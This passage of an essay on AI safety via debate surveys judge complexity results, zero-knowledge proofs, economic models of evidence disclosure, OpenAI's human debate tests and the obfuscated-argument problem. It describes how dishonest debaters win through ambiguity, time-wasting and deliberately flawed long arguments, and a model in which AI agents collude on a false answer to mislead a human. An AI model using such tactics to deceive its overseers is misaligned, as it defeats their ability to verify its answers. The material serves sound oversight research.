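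Their basic protocol is for problems that can be computed by a circuit, a network of simple gates that each combine two bits into one. Alice writes down the output of every gate. Bob either accepts her account or names one gate whose output does not follow from its inputs. The judge reads the gate's name, which takes log₂ s bits if the circuit has s gates, and then three more bits for the gate's output and two inputs. For a circuit with a million gates, the judge reads 23 bits. In the sum game, Alice would similarly write out all her partial sums at the start, and Bob would point to one bad addition or one false number.

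The same method can shorten the judging of other debates. After a debate, Alice writes out each step of the calculation the judge would have used to reach a verdict, and Bob points to a step he disputes. The judge then checks only that step. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that the problems a judge can settle by reading on the order of log n bits, where n is the length of the input, are exactly those in PSPACE/poly. This class is PSPACE plus a fixed hint of polynomial length for each input length.

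They estimate that the judge has to read around 20 bits for an input of a million bits, however hard the problem. That figure leaves out a constant factor. If the judge's calculation takes n³ gates, for example, the protocol needs 63 bits, which is still very little for a human to read.

The judge must read something other than the debaters' arguments, as Brown-Cohen and colleagues show in a proof about the minimum number of bits. The proof uses two inputs that differ in a single bit but have opposite answers. Alice argues as she honestly would about the first input, and Bob argues as he honestly would about the second. The resulting transcript could have come from either input, with a different debater lying in each case. A judge who reads the whole transcript but not the disputed bit therefore cannot tell who is honest. In partition terms, both states remain in the judge's cell. Irving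 and colleagues similarly point out that two debaters cannot usefully argue over whether a coin landed heads if nobody ever shows it.

A judge can therefore reach the correct verdict after checking one gate, without knowing what the other gates do or why the answer is right. The judge's evidence is that this gate was correct and that Bob would have pointed to a faulty gate if there were one. Brown-Cohen and colleagues assume debaters with unlimited computing power, in effect setting c to 1, and don't address how much a judge must read when that power is limited.

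### Oversight without understanding

Rohin Shah defended the idea of oversight without understanding in an online exchange with the commenter bhauth, who had proposed this test case. An inventor shows your boss a box that supposedly produces electricity forever. You object that perpetual motion is impossible, but your boss has never heard of it. The inventor plugs something in, the box supplies some power, and your boss is convinced.

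Shah replied that you could at least point out that a little electricity doesn't prove the supply is endless. You could also break your argument into parts.

- Energy cannot be created or destroyed.
- Electricity is a form of energy.
- The box has no infinite source of energy.
- Together, these three claims imply that the box cannot produce electricity forever.

The inventor has to dispute at least one of them. The debate then continues on only one disputed claim. If that is the first claim, you might argue that physicists have tested the law many times, that the results support it and that scientists overwhelmingly accept it. Eventually the dispute might depend only on the outcome of one experiment, which the boss can run. The boss would then know who won without knowing why perpetual motion is impossible. Shah thinks debate should work this way.

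According to bhauth, the problem was getting from a few experiments to a general law. Physicists do this with concepts such as potential energy and entropy. A judge without those concepts would have to consider every type of machine separately, and there are far too many. The debaters also couldn't rely on scientific consensus if they were AI systems that knew things no trusted authority had yet accepted. The judge might also ask what energy is, bhauth added, and find that nobody could explain it.

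Shah granted that a debate without appeals to authority would be longer and that he could not say in detail how it would go. But he doubted that a judge given unlimited time and explanation would fail to grasp the debaters' concepts, and he would want developers to keep the gap between judge and debaters fairly small. When bhauth answered that people already fail to understand one another across much smaller gaps, Shah replied that people's arguments are far shorter. He added that people usually try to get the other person to understand their position, which debate does not require.

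Irving and colleagues had already given an example that supports Shah. Two debaters agree that free functors are left adjoints of forgetful functors, that forgetful functors are unique, and that left adjoints are unique. One of them, Alice, denies that free functors are therefore unique. A judge who has never heard of a functor can see from the form of the argument that she is wrong. But the judge has learned only that the premises lead to the conclusion, and relies on the debaters for the premises. This works less well for the perpetual-motion box, where the debaters dispute whether the evidence supports a law, which the form of the argument does not settle.

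Even where debate works, the judge may gain only limited knowledge. *Intuitionistic Epistemic Logic*, a 2014 paper on knowledge in constructive mathematics, allows that people can know a theorem without being able to prove it, provided they understand its content and can use it in their reasoning. Shah's boss lacks the proof but knows what it means for a box to run out of power. The judge of the functor debate has neither the proof nor an understanding of the claim, and knows at most that a certain sentence is true. If the debaters know what the sentence means and the judge does not, it is doubtful that the three have common knowledge of the same claim.

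Shah also asks only for the best answer that the AI's knowledge allows, which is a lower standard than truth. He therefore doesn't expect debate to handle a case in which both debaters sincerely believe in the box. In that case, the judge could do everything right and still end up with a false belief.

### What a verifier knows after an interactive proof

Cryptographers faced a similar question in the 1980s, when they began to study interactive proofs. In these proofs, a powerful prover tries to convince a weaker verifier of a claim by answering the verifier's questions. Zero-knowledge proofs are an extreme case, because the verifier learns only that the claim is true and is convinced without understanding why.

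*Zero-Knowledge and An Epistemic Characterization of it* (Wang, 2020) presents a standard example. The prover claims that two networks of points and lines are the same except for the labels on their points, and knows a relabelling that turns one into the other. In each round, the prover randomly scrambles the labels of one network and sends the result. The verifier then tosses a coin to choose one of the original networks, and the prover must show how to relabel it to get the scrambled one.

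If the two networks are the same, the prover can always answer. If they are different, the scrambled network can match at most one of them, so the prover fails at least half the time. A false claim has about a one in a million chance of surviving 20 rounds. The verifier never sees how to turn one original network into the other. It could have produced an equally convincing record alone, by tossing the coin first and then scrambling the network the coin picked. The record is therefore no evidence for an outsider who doesn't know that the coin was tossed after the scrambling.

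On the usual definition of knowledge, people know everything that follows from their information, so the verifier already knew before the conversation whether the networks were the same, because the two diagrams settle it. Halpern, Moses and Tuttle (1988), in *A Knowledge-Based Analysis of Zero Knowledge*, therefore defined interactive proofs in terms of what they called practical knowledge, but left open how to express zero knowledge in such terms. Halpern, Pass and Raman (2009), in *An epistemic characterization of zero knowledge*, gave a formula for it. Roughly, if the verifier knows that it will be able to compute something after the conversation, it already knows that it could have computed it beforehand with almost the same probability of success.

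Fischer and Zuck (1987), in *Relative Knowledge and Belief*, worked out what the verifier gains from a similar protocol in which the prover claims to know a square root of a number in modular arithmetic. They say a party knows a value only if an efficient algorithm can extract it from what that party has seen. They prove that after t successful rounds, the verifier believes with confidence 1 − δ that the prover can compute the root with probability at least 1 − ε, where δ = 1/(2ᵗε). After 20 successful rounds, δ and ε can both be as small as 1/1024.

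The verifier's belief that the prover knows a root is one of the levels that common knowledge requires. The prover sees every coin toss and therefore knows that the verifier has accepted. Unless the verifier thought the claim very unlikely to begin with, the two come close to common knowledge that the prover knows a root. A debate verdict does not give the judge a belief about what Alice knows.

The verifier reaches this point without trusting anyone, because Fischer and Zuck do not assign probabilities to the strategies a dishonest prover might use. Their bound holds for every efficient strategy, and anyone who knows the rules can work it out. The coin tosses serve the same purpose as Bob's search for errors in a debate, but everyone knows how often a fair coin lands heads, while perhaps only Bob knows how hard he searched.

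Interactive proofs can in principle settle as many problems as debate can. Adi Shamir proved in 1990 that a single prover can convince a randomized verifier of the answer to any problem in PSPACE. But his method requires translating the claim into exact algebra, which nobody knows how to do for a question like whether to go to Alaska or Bali.

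## What competing debaters choose to reveal

Alice and Bob can show the judge evidence such as a hotel bill or a letter from the passport office, although they cannot reduce the choice between Alaska and Bali to algebra. Economists have long studied disputes in which advocates know the facts and choose which to disclose. Under the right conditions, two advocates who want opposite verdicts will together reveal everything they know, even though neither is trying to inform anyone.

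### When the judge can check every document

Suppose five documents of equal weight bear on the vacation, three favouring Alaska and two favouring Bali. Alice and Bob each have all five, and can withhold documents but not forge them. The judge is credulous, taking each document at face value and never wondering what is missing.

| Who speaks | What the judge sees | The judge's count |
|---|---|---|
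| Alice alone | three documents for Alaska | Alaska, 3–0 |
| Bob alone | two documents for Bali | Bali, 2–0 |
| both | all five | Alaska, 3–2 |

Alice and Bob each want to show the judge what the other would like to hide. Milgrom and Roberts (1986), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, found that when the parties' interests conflict sharply enough, competition can reduce or even remove the judge's need for prior knowledge and strategic sophistication. Gentzkow and Kamenica (2011), in *Competition in Persuasion*, stated the underlying condition generally. If in every state some party wants the judge to know that state, full disclosure is the only equilibrium. Unlike Ann and Ben, the parties don't have to report sincere opinions.

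A shrewder judge could manage with Bob alone. If the judge knows that Bob has all five documents and Bob shows only two, the judge can infer that the other three are against him. Milgrom and Roberts found that a sophisticated and well-informed judge may not need competition between debaters.

Once the debaters have presented all five documents, the contents are common knowledge. If the judge and debaters also share a prior, they have the same posterior, and that is common knowledge too. But this assumes they all know that there is no sixth document. A judge who doesn't know how many there are can rule out a sixth only by reasoning that one of the debaters would have shown it. The credulous judge never reasons this way, and so can reach the right opinion without knowing that the evidence is complete.

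### Evidence that only one side has

The argument also assumed that Alice and Bob had the same documents. Gentzkow and Kamenica use an example of two drug companies to show what can happen otherwise. Each drug works for a given patient with probability 0.2, and each company can either let patients find out whether its drug works for them or say nothing. Half the patients always buy whichever drug looks better. The other half buy that drug only if it is more likely than not to work. The table gives the share of all patients who buy from the first company, then the second.

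| | Second company silent | Second company discloses |
|---|---|---|
| First company silent | 25%, 25% | 40%, 20% |
| First company discloses | 20%, 40% | 34%, 34% |

Each company does better by staying silent whatever the other does, so patients learn nothing. If the two companies colluded to maximise their joint sales, they would both disclose. Competing companies would also disclose fully if each could reveal how well its rival's drug works. So in a debate, Bob needs access to the evidence against Alice's claim as well as a motive to use it.

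Sometimes a debater has no evidence to show and can't prove that she has none. Suppose Alice has a relevant document four times in five, and it is equally likely to help or hurt her. If she shows only helpful documents, then two-thirds of the time that she shows nothing, she is hiding a harmful document, and the rest of the time she has none. The judge can't tell these cases apart, and Bob can't help if he has never seen her document.

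*Multi-Sender Disclosure with Costs* (Kartik, Lee and Suen, 2026) analyses two advocates in this position, each with independent evidence. When disclosure costs nothing, each advocate discloses exactly what they would disclose alone. So adding an opponent gives the judge more evidence, but it doesn't make Alice reveal more of hers.

If disclosing evidence takes money, time or effort, adding an opponent can leave the judge worse off. Alice then withholds documents that would help her only slightly, so when she is silent the judge may think her claim less likely than she does. She expects any evidence from Bob to move the judge, on average, towards her own belief, which makes silence less damaging, so she discloses less. Kartik and colleagues show that the judge can lose more from this than he gains from Bob's evidence, even if Bob and Alice want opposite verdicts. If concealing evidence carries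 a penalty instead, such as the risk of a fine, the effect reverses and each advocate discloses more when the other does. A debate in which every statement uses up scarce time resembles the first case, and a rule that punishes omissions discovered later would move it towards the second.

### Claims the judge cannot verify

Now suppose the judge cannot tell a genuine document from a forgery. Alice and Bob can write anything without penalty, which economists call cheap talk. If each cares only about winning, the verdict cannot depend on the truth. However the judge responds to their messages, they have the same messages to choose from and the same prize to win whether Alaska or Bali is better, so they are playing the same zero-sum game in both cases. Best play in such a game gives Alice a fixed chance of winning, so she wins as often when she is wrong as when she is right. Kartik and colleagues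 also point out that adding cheap talk to their model would change nothing.

Advisers who have some stake in a good decision may reveal more. Krishna and Morgan (2001), in *A Model of Expertise*, study perfectly informed experts whose own welfare depends on the decision, but who want to sway it in different directions or by different amounts. A single expert withholds a good deal of information. If the decision maker consults two experts in turn, there is still no equilibrium in which they reveal everything they know. *Communication with Multiple Senders* (2025) describes a setting in which the decision maker cannot fully learn the truth even from arbitrarily many senders. But Gentzkow and Kamenica cite a 2002 result by Battaglini that two experts can usually sustain a fully revealing equilibrium if the uncertainty has several dimensions.

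Debate falls between cheap talk and the five genuine documents, because the judge can't check most of what the debaters write but can check a leaf. Checking a leaf may be enough to make the debaters reveal everything, since Lipman and Seppi show in *Partial Provability in Communication Games* that interested parties can sometimes reveal everything even when they can prove very little. For this to happen, the possibility of proof has to deter lies about what can't be proved.

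### Too little time to show everything

Even genuine evidence may take too long to present. In *Debates and Decisions*, Glazer and Rubinstein (2001) consider a question with five aspects, each of which favours one of two debaters. The debater favoured by at least three should win. Both debaters know all five aspects, but each can reveal only those in its own favour and cannot lie about them. The judge has time for only two arguments in total.

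If each debater makes one argument, a judge who only counts arguments will nearly always see a tie. Glazer and Rubinstein therefore look for the rule that leads to the fewest mistakes across the 32 possible states.

| Who makes the two arguments | Fewest possible mistakes |
|---|---|
| one debater makes both | 4 |
| each makes one, at the same time | 5 |
| each makes one, in turn | 3 |

When a single debater speaks and can win by revealing any two favourable aspects, the judge makes ten mistakes, one for each state in which the debater has exactly two. The judge does better by accepting only two aspects from among 1, 2 and 3, or the pair 4 and 5. A debater with three favourable aspects always has such a pair, and a debater with exactly two now wins in only four states.

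The best rule for debaters who speak in turn looks stranger.

| First debater cites | Second debater wins only by citing |
|---|---|
| aspect 1 | aspect 2 |
| aspect 2 | aspect 3 or 5 |
| aspect 3 | aspect 4 |
| aspect 4 | aspect 2 or 5 |
| aspect 5 | aspect 1 or 4 |

All five aspects carry equal weight, but aspects 1 and 3 do not count as answers to each other. The rule works because the judge learns from what the second debater fails to cite. If the first debater cites aspect 1 and the second replies with aspect 3, then aspect 2 must favour the first debater, or the second would have cited it. The judge then puts the probability that the first debater deserves to win at 0.75. If the second debater replies with aspect 2 instead, this probability is 0.2. Both debaters know the right verdict for certain, so even under the best rule the judge can remain much less certain than they are.

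People seem to interpret omissions this way. Glazer and Rubinstein asked 38 students how best to answer evidence that education had got worse in Bangkok, using equally good evidence that it had improved in Mexico City, Manila, Cairo or Brussels. Half chose Manila, as if citing a more distant city would concede that education had got worse in the Far East. But a judge would probably need a lot of coaching to apply the table above, and the best rule based only on whether a city is in the Far East leads to seven mistakes.

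If debaters are allowed to make false claims, a much simpler rule always gives the correct verdict. The first debater names three aspects that it claims favour it, and the second wins by proving that one of them does not. If the second debater can't, the judge knows that all three claims are true without checking any of them. If it can, the judge infers that the first debater did not have three favourable aspects to name. Provided everyone knows that both debaters know the facts and play to win, it becomes common knowledge which side has the majority of aspects, though the judge may not know which ones. Holland, Zhu and Xue found in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) that a correct verdict does not determine what else the transcript conveys.

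### Evidence that works only in combination

In Glazer and Rubinstein's example, every aspect matters on its own. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (Kovařík and Carey, 2019) also allows for facts that are uninformative until the judge has seen others. In its model, both debaters see the whole state of the world. Each gives an answer between 0 and 1, and they then take turns revealing N facts each. The judge updates correctly on the facts but ignores the debaters' reasons for choosing them. The debater whose answer is closer to the judge's final estimate wins.

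Their positive result is that the true answer wins if it depends on at most N facts. Either debater can then reveal all the relevant facts without help, and the opponent can't stop this. The judge reaches the same answer as the debaters.

This can fail when the answer depends on N + 1 facts. In the worst case, the debate can then end as far from the truth as possible, and for some questions the error is 1/2 on average. Suppose that in the earlier example, where the claim is that two coins landed differently, both debaters see both coins but each may make only one statement. If Alice reveals one coin, Bob can talk about something irrelevant, and the judge's estimate stays at 1/2. A debater who answers "fifty-fifty" can always keep the estimate there, so both debaters give that answer even though they know how the coins landed. Ann and Ben also stayed at 1/2, but they were honest and each had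 seen only one coin.

Some questions are unfair to one side. Suppose Alice argues that a bridge is safe and Bob argues that it isn't. The bridge is safe only if all ten of its bolts are sound, and the judge thinks each bolt is as likely to be sound as not. If all ten are sound but Alice has time to show only five, the judge gives her claim a probability of 1/32, as long as Bob doesn't mention the other five.

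Both failures depend on the judge not asking why a debater left something out. A sceptical judge would notice that Bob had not produced a broken bolt, though doing so would have taken him only one statement. In the coin example, the judge could rule against any debater who declined to reveal a coin when the other had revealed one. An honest debater would always reveal a coin and win, and a liar would lose either way. Milgrom and Roberts noted that in some settings competition and sophisticated scepticism are enough only when combined. But a sceptical judge has to know which facts are missing and that the debaters could have shown them.

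High confidence does not show that the judge has converged. Suppose ten coins, each with a 1 per cent chance of heads, have all landed heads, and the judge must decide whether the number of heads is odd. The judge initially gives "odd" a probability of 9 per cent, which rises to 92 per cent after one coin is revealed and falls to 7 per cent after the next. The judge keeps changing sides and is confident every time, so the winner may be whoever speaks last. Kovařík and Carey therefore suggest testing whether reversing the order of speakers makes a large difference to the result. If it does, the debate is probably not tracking the truth.

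A liar can also waste the judge's time. Gentzkow and Kamenica's results assume that nobody can hide another party's information by sending useless messages, but in Kovařík and Carey's model, a debater can point to an obscure apparent problem whose solution is equally obscure. The honest debater must then use one or more statements to explain it away, and may run out of statements before getting to the point.

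Time limits do less harm when each piece of evidence is independent, as in a list of pros and cons, but they can still produce the wrong answer. Suppose the judge starts with even odds on Alice's claim. Alice has three pieces of evidence, which multiply the odds in favour of her claim by 4, 2 and 2, and Bob has one, which multiplies the odds against it by 8. All the evidence together gives odds of 16 to 8 in favour, or a probability of 2/3. If each debater can make only one statement, the judge hears Alice's strongest evidence and Bob's, and arrives at 1/3. With three statements each, the judge hears all the evidence and arrives at 2/3. In general, the error depends on the difference in strength between the evidence each side leaves out.

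Debaters in this model can reveal only single facts, which makes it a harsh test of debate. Kovařík and Carey think real debates may depend on broader claims, such as "this brown patch is the dog's ear", which commit a debater to many facts at once. The judge can then catch a lie by checking only one of those facts, much as with the list of three aspects.

### When all the debaters give the same answer

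In all these cases, the judge learned from the debaters because one of them had a reason to contradict the other. *Rational Alignments of Superintelligences via Debates* (Sornwanee, 2026) shows that this reason can disappear when debaters are free to choose the same answer. In its model, n AI agents know the correct answer to a question and a human does not. The agents commit to answers one after another, each seeing the earlier ones. If they all agree, there is no debate and the human must accept their answer. Otherwise, they debate for a fixed number of rounds, each presenting one piece of evidence per round for its own answer, and the human chooses among the proposed answers.

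The human treats each piece of evidence as if nobody had picked it to persuade. Each piece adds 1 to the score of the answer it supports, or 1 + λ if that answer is true, so a positive λ makes the truth easier to argue for. The probability the human assigns to an answer is proportional to e raised to its score. An agent gets a reward of 1 if the human picks it. If several agents gave the winning answer, one of them is picked at random. An agent also gets ε if the human is right, so an agent with a negative ε slightly prefers the human to be wrong.

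Sornwanee proves two theorems for questions with two possible answers, when λ and ε are small and the debate is long enough to outweigh the human's initial opinion.

| | Even number of agents | Odd number of agents |
|---|---|---|
| λ > 0 and ε < 0 | all give the true answer | all give the false answer |
| λ < 0 and ε > 0 | all give the false answer | all give the true answer |

Because λ is small, the answer that more agents support has more evidence and wins. With only two agents, any disagreement is a tie, and λ determines the winner. If λ is positive, a lone liar loses, so both agents tell the truth.

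With three agents there can be no tie, so ε decides the outcome. Suppose ε is negative and the first agent tells the truth. If the second also tells the truth, the third will join them, and each has a 1/3 chance of the reward. If the second lies, the third can put either answer in the majority and share the win with one other agent. Because ε is negative, the third slightly prefers the human to be mistaken, so it lies too. Lying therefore raises the second agent's chance from 1/3 to 1/2 and leaves the first with almost nothing. The first agent foresees this and lies as well, and the other two follow.

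The human now hears three experts agree and has to accept a false answer without seeing any evidence. This resembles the end of Ann and Ben's conversation, except that none of the agents believes what it has said. If the agents know that they have all seen the correct answer, they have common knowledge that the human's answer is wrong. A human who knew the sign of ε could work out the truth, since there are only two possible answers, but the rules would still require accepting the false one.

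The odd-even pattern arises because the model's agents reason perfectly to the last move and act on even a very slight preference, so real systems may not show it as clearly. With two debaters, the model's outcome depends entirely on λ. They tell the truth if the true answer is easier to argue for, which is close to Irving and colleagues' assumption that lying is harder than refuting a lie. If the false answer is easier, both debaters give it and neither has any reason to object.

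## Arguments whose flaw neither debater can locate

The rules of a debate partly determine whether the truth is easier to argue for than a falsehood. In 2019, researchers at OpenAI began testing those rules with people in place of AI systems. When a dishonest debater found a way to win, they changed the rules to prevent it. They stopped several tricks this way, but could not stop dishonest debaters from winning with arguments whose flaw neither side could locate.

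### Tests with human debaters

Barnes, Christiano and colleagues took the questions for their tests, described in *Writeup* (2020), from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short, tricky problems that need little mathematics. One is about what happens to the water level when a floating ice cube containing a large air bubble melts. The debaters understood the physics, but the judges did not. One debater argued honestly for the right answer, while the other defended a clearly worse one by whatever means worked. The researchers wanted judges to pick the right answer more than 90 per cent of the time after reading for at most ten minutes. They set the target this high because they thought an honest debater should have a clear and systematic advantage, not just a measurable one.

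At first the debaters exchanged free text, which did not work reliably even with very able judges who spent about an hour on a debate. A liar could avoid giving a definite answer. One pretended not to understand when asked whether the answer would change if an iceberg varied in density, then asked a new question. A liar could also break the problem down in the wrong way and then make only statements that were true but led to the wrong answer within that framework. An honest debater who focused on attacking the framework seemed to do worse than one who built their own case.

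The researchers therefore divided the debate into rounds. In each round, both debaters simultaneously make a few short claims supporting their position, then object to specific claims their opponent made. One disputed claim becomes the subject of the next round, and whoever wins the last round wins the debate. This makes it much harder for a debater to change the subject.

*Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, December 2020) added a rule against misleading frameworks. A debater may accept each of the opponent's claims but dispute whether together they support the answer. It also changed the judge's task from ruling on whether claims are true to deciding which debater's answer to a question is better. Whether a claim is true can be unclear even when nobody is lying, as with "The King of France is bald" when France has no king.

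### Cross-examination

Ambiguous wording was harder to deal with. In a debate about an iceberg containing air, one debater argued that when the air escapes, the iceberg sinks lower and displaces more water, so the water spills over. The argument depends on switching between two meanings of "the iceberg".

| The opponent disputes that | "The iceberg" then means | Why the defence works |
|---|---|---|
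| its displacement increases | the ice alone | the ice does sink lower |
| the water therefore spills over | the ice and the air | more displacement in total would raise the water |

No single meaning supports both steps. But the judge looks closely at only one step, and an honest debater limited to 250 characters could not reliably explain the switch in meaning.

Cross-examination is meant to prevent this. The system saves a copy of each debater immediately after it makes a statement, and the opponent can later ask that copy what the statement meant, for example whether "the iceberg" includes the air. The copy has not seen the rest of the debate, so it can't adapt its answer to later arguments. If it consistently answers "the ice alone", the honest debater disputes that the water spills over. If it consistently includes the air, the honest debater disputes the increase in displacement. If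 its answers vary, the honest debater can ask several times and show the judge two conflicting answers.

Nobody can save a copy of a human debater, so Barnes and Christiano suggested either bringing in a teammate who had read the debate only up to the statement in question, or returning to that point and replaying the debate whenever an answer was surprising.

Cross-examination also matters for common knowledge, because the judge and debaters cannot have common knowledge of a claim unless they have the same claim in mind. In theory, cross-examination extends the class of problems debate can solve from PSPACE to NEXP, which includes problems whose solutions take exponentially long to check. Like Irving and colleagues' original result, this assumes debaters with unlimited computing power.

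### A hundred steps and one flaw

When two debaters each say that the other has made a mistake, the judge cannot tell which dispute is worth pursuing, but the debaters often can. Barnes and Christiano therefore let a debater choose the subject of the next round by giving up a small part of its score. Barnes explained in an interview with Filan (2021) that an honest debater who pursues a real mistake eventually exposes it and regains the lost points, while a liar who pursues an imaginary one keeps losing points.

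An honest debater can only point out the mistake in an argument if they know where it is. Barnes had this problem when she played both sides of a debate about how far water squirts from two pipes. She was confident that without friction it would squirt equally far from both, since otherwise one could build a perpetual motion machine. On the dishonest side, she argued that the water from one pipe would go further, using Bernoulli's principle, which says that pressure is lower where a fluid flows faster. On the honest side, she was fairly sure this was wrong but could not find the error. Under the rules, an argument stood if the opponent could not show a flaw in it.

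In what Barnes and Christiano call an obfuscated argument, both debaters know that the conclusion is wrong, but the argument is long, only a few of its steps are false, and neither debater knows which ones. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) says that the opponent "can do no better than random guessing".

Suppose Alice defends a false claim with a 100-step argument that needs every step to be right, and exactly one is wrong. Bob knows that the claim is false, but to him each step looks 99 per cent likely to be correct. He picks a step at random for the judge to check, so Alice wins 99 debates in 100. Repeatedly halving the dispute, as in the sum game, would not help Bob, because he would have to guess which half contains the error each time.

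The chance that Bob exposes a false claim, c in the earlier formula, is now 0.01. A judge who starts with even odds and knows that c is 0.01 should be only 50.3 per cent confident in a claim that survives. But a judge who starts with the same odds and still thinks c is 0.9 will be 91 per cent confident in it.

Alice can write such an argument without knowing where its flaw is. Barnes and Christiano show how to do this in formal logic, where X → Y means "if X, then Y" and is false only when X is true and Y is false. To defend a false claim F, Alice picks an unrelated claim A that both debaters think has an even chance of being true. She then asserts A and A → F. Since F is false, exactly one of these is false, but Bob can tell which only if he knows whether A is true. Alice supports both assertions in the same way, using two more such claims, B and C. She now has four steps, at least one of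 which is false.

| A | B or C | The false step |
|---|---|---|
| true | C is true | C → (A → F) |
| true | C is false | (C → (A → F)) → (A → F) |
| false | B is true | B → A |
| false | B is false | (B → A) → A |

Each row has a probability of 1/4. If Alice repeats the procedure until she has split the argument seven times, she has 128 steps, each equally likely to be the false one.

Outside formal logic, the liar chooses sub-claims that sound like something an honest debater would say, that have about an even chance of being true if the liar's answer is wrong, and that would be useful premises if false. After repeating this many times, the liar is either defending something true or has collected enough false premises to support the wrong answer easily.

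It is uncertain how often this would work in practice. Barnes and Christiano reported that, as far as they could tell, they could construct such arguments for every physics question they had been studying. They saw no easy way to find the flaws short of examining every step. But they had not systematically tested whether other experts could find the flaws, and Barnes told Filan that the team's experiments had not robustly shown that the tactic works. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) write in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* that obfuscation "emerged naturally" in these tests. That is a fair description of how the problem was discovered, but it doesn't establish how common the problem would be.

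### Why the judge cannot distrust every long argument

A judge who rejects any long argument that the opponent insists is flawed would reject Alice's 100 steps. The judge would also reject a sound argument of 100 steps, because a dishonest opponent can also say that there must be a mistake somewhere and that it is too hard to find.

The judge can learn very little from checking a few steps, because 99 of the 100 steps in Alice's argument would pass, and all of them would if it were sound. A judge who starts with even odds that the argument is sound, and checks steps at random, must check 89 without finding a flaw to become 90 per cent confident that it is sound, which is most of the work the debate was supposed to save.

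Some obfuscated arguments look suspicious. Barnes and Christiano give the example of RSA-2048, a number that is the product of two primes that are extremely hard to find. An honest debater can show that the number has prime factors by using a standard test and proving that the test is reliable. A liar can argue that it has none by dividing the possible factors into a lower and an upper range and asserting that neither contains one. The honest debater knows that at least one assertion is false, but anyone who could reliably tell which one is false could also factor the number. The honest debater might persuade the judge that mistakes in the proof would be easy to find, while factors are hard to find. The judge could then treat the lack of a known mistake as evidence for the proof but not for the liar's argument.

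Barnes and Christiano found no comparable difference in their physics debates. They considered whether an argument should be suspect if it differs from the debater's actual reasons for believing the conclusion, but honest arguments often differ too. An expert may see the answer quickly using concepts and instincts built up over years. To convince a layperson, the expert has to justify those instincts or find a longer argument that doesn't rely on them. Two of the honest arguments they wrote out had about 30 parts each when less than half complete, and an error in any of many parts could have undermined the whole argument.

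### Attempted remedies

The most reliable remedy is for both debaters to write out their arguments in full and for a model trained to imitate a human judge to check every step. One reader suggested that each debater could instead quote unsupported passages from the other's full write-up. Barnes agreed that this would work and thought it close to how people would run debates in practice, but it covers only arguments short enough to write down. Debate was attractive because a short transcript might establish that an exponentially longer argument is sound. Barnes and Christiano concluded that if debaters can do only a polynomial amount of computation, the judge can trust only conclusions in MA, the class of problems for which a randomized checker can verify a polynomial-length proof.

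Another suggestion was to debate whether the opponent's argument is obfuscated. Barnes saw this as the obvious next step, but doubted that an honest debater could always justify the suspicion. A physicist who has solved many problems may feel that one approach will get messy and another will not, but be unable to argue for this any further. An AI system may similarly rely on a rule of thumb because it worked throughout training. To defend the rule in a debate, the system would have to say how well it worked on each half of the training data, then on each half of whichever half was disputed, and so on. Barnes thought it unreasonable to expect a system to remember this. For this kind of knowledge, she looked to a separate proposal by Christiano, called learning the prior or imitative generalization, which aims to make what a model learns from data trustworthy without verifying each conclusion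 by debate.

Barnes and Christiano noticed that rewarding only wins encourages overconfidence. If a claim has a 98 per cent chance of being true, then 98 times in 100 a liar who says 99.99 per cent will look better than an honest debater who says 98 per cent. They therefore adopted a proper scoring rule, which helps in principle because a debater gets the highest average score by stating the probability it believes.

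Suppose Bob gives each of Alice's 100 steps a probability of 99 per cent and she gives each 99.99 per cent. Each debater's score is the natural logarithm of the probability they gave to the judge's finding, so Alice gains about 0.01 on Bob when the step is right and loses about 4.6 when it is wrong. If one debate in 100 reaches a wrong step, she gains about 1 point from the others and loses 4.6 on that one, so lying lowers her score relative to Bob's on average. But it takes about as many debates as there are steps for the difference to show. The judge must also be extremely accurate. If Alice's argument were sound and the judge mistakenly rejected one correct step in 100, the scores would be the same as if she had lied. In the honest physics arguments, the largest gap between the debaters' probabilities for a leaf was about 100 per cent to 96. Barnes and Christiano thought the judge would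 often need to be at least 99 per cent confident to favour the honest side, and that this was probably unreasonable.

The judge could also accept only arguments in which random checking would find a flaw, either because they are short or because they remain valid unless many steps are wrong. Li, Xun and colleagues (2026) give an example of the second kind in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*. The judge will accept a claim if most of 99 published papers are sound and support it. If Alice says that 66 do, but the claim fails this test, she must be wrong about at least 17, so Bob has at least a one in four chance of catching her by checking one of the 66 at random. If she says that 50 do, she may be wrong about only one, and he might have to check all 50. Later protocols restrict debaters to arguments that can survive some errors. However, Barnes and Christiano believed that many important decisions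 have no supporting argument that is short or robust enough.

*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, from 2024, considers testing a dishonest debater with a question whose answer the opponent already knows. In the factoring example, Bob could multiply two primes of his own and ask a fresh copy of Alice whether the product has a factor in a certain range. If she says no when the answer is yes, he can prove her wrong, because he knows the factors. This would show that she is willing to assert things she has no way of knowing. But for some problems it is too hard to invent a question together with its answer, and Alice may be able to tell a test question from a real one. A reader also pointed out that the copy could say "I don't know". One of the researchers replied that this would count against Alice only if the two questions were known to be similarly difficult, and that they did not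 know how to make this precise.

### What the debaters cannot show the judge

Suppose that Alice and Bob are copies of the same network and both give Alice's claim a probability of 1 per cent. Each has good reason to think that the other does too, so they may have a common p-belief, with p close to 1, that the claim is false. The judge does not share in this common belief. The judge reads that Alice stands by all her steps and that Bob thinks one of them is wrong but can't say which. The transcript could have been the same if the argument had been sound and Bob had been lying. The judge can't rule out either possibility, so the three do not have common knowledge that the claim is false, even if both debaters know it is.

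If the judge could trust the debaters to report their real probabilities, it would not matter that Bob can't find the flaw. Both would say 1 per cent, and a judge who shared their prior could adopt that figure, as the stranger did after listening to Ann and Ben. But Alice would lose if she said 1 per cent, so she says 99. Bob says 1 per cent, but he would say the same if he thought the argument was sound. Cross-examination doesn't help, because the copy of Alice also wants to win and can give the same false figure every time. A scoring rule gives Alice a reason to report her real probability only if the judge can later find out whether the claim is true. If the judge could do that, there would be little need for a debate.

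As Barnes told Filan, a transcript supports the winner's answer only if we assume that the unchallenged claims were correct. Even if Bob is highly skilled and motivated, he may leave the false step in an obfuscated argument unchallenged because he can't tell it apart from the other 99 steps.

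## Rules under which an honest debater of limited power can win

Bob loses to obfuscated arguments because the rules require him to find the false step. Since 2023, theorists have looked for rules under which an honest debater can win without much more computing power than a dishonest one. Such rules could also help the judge, who in the original game had to guess how likely Bob was to expose a false claim. In one of the newer protocols, anyone who knows the rules can calculate that chance.

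### What a protocol has to guarantee

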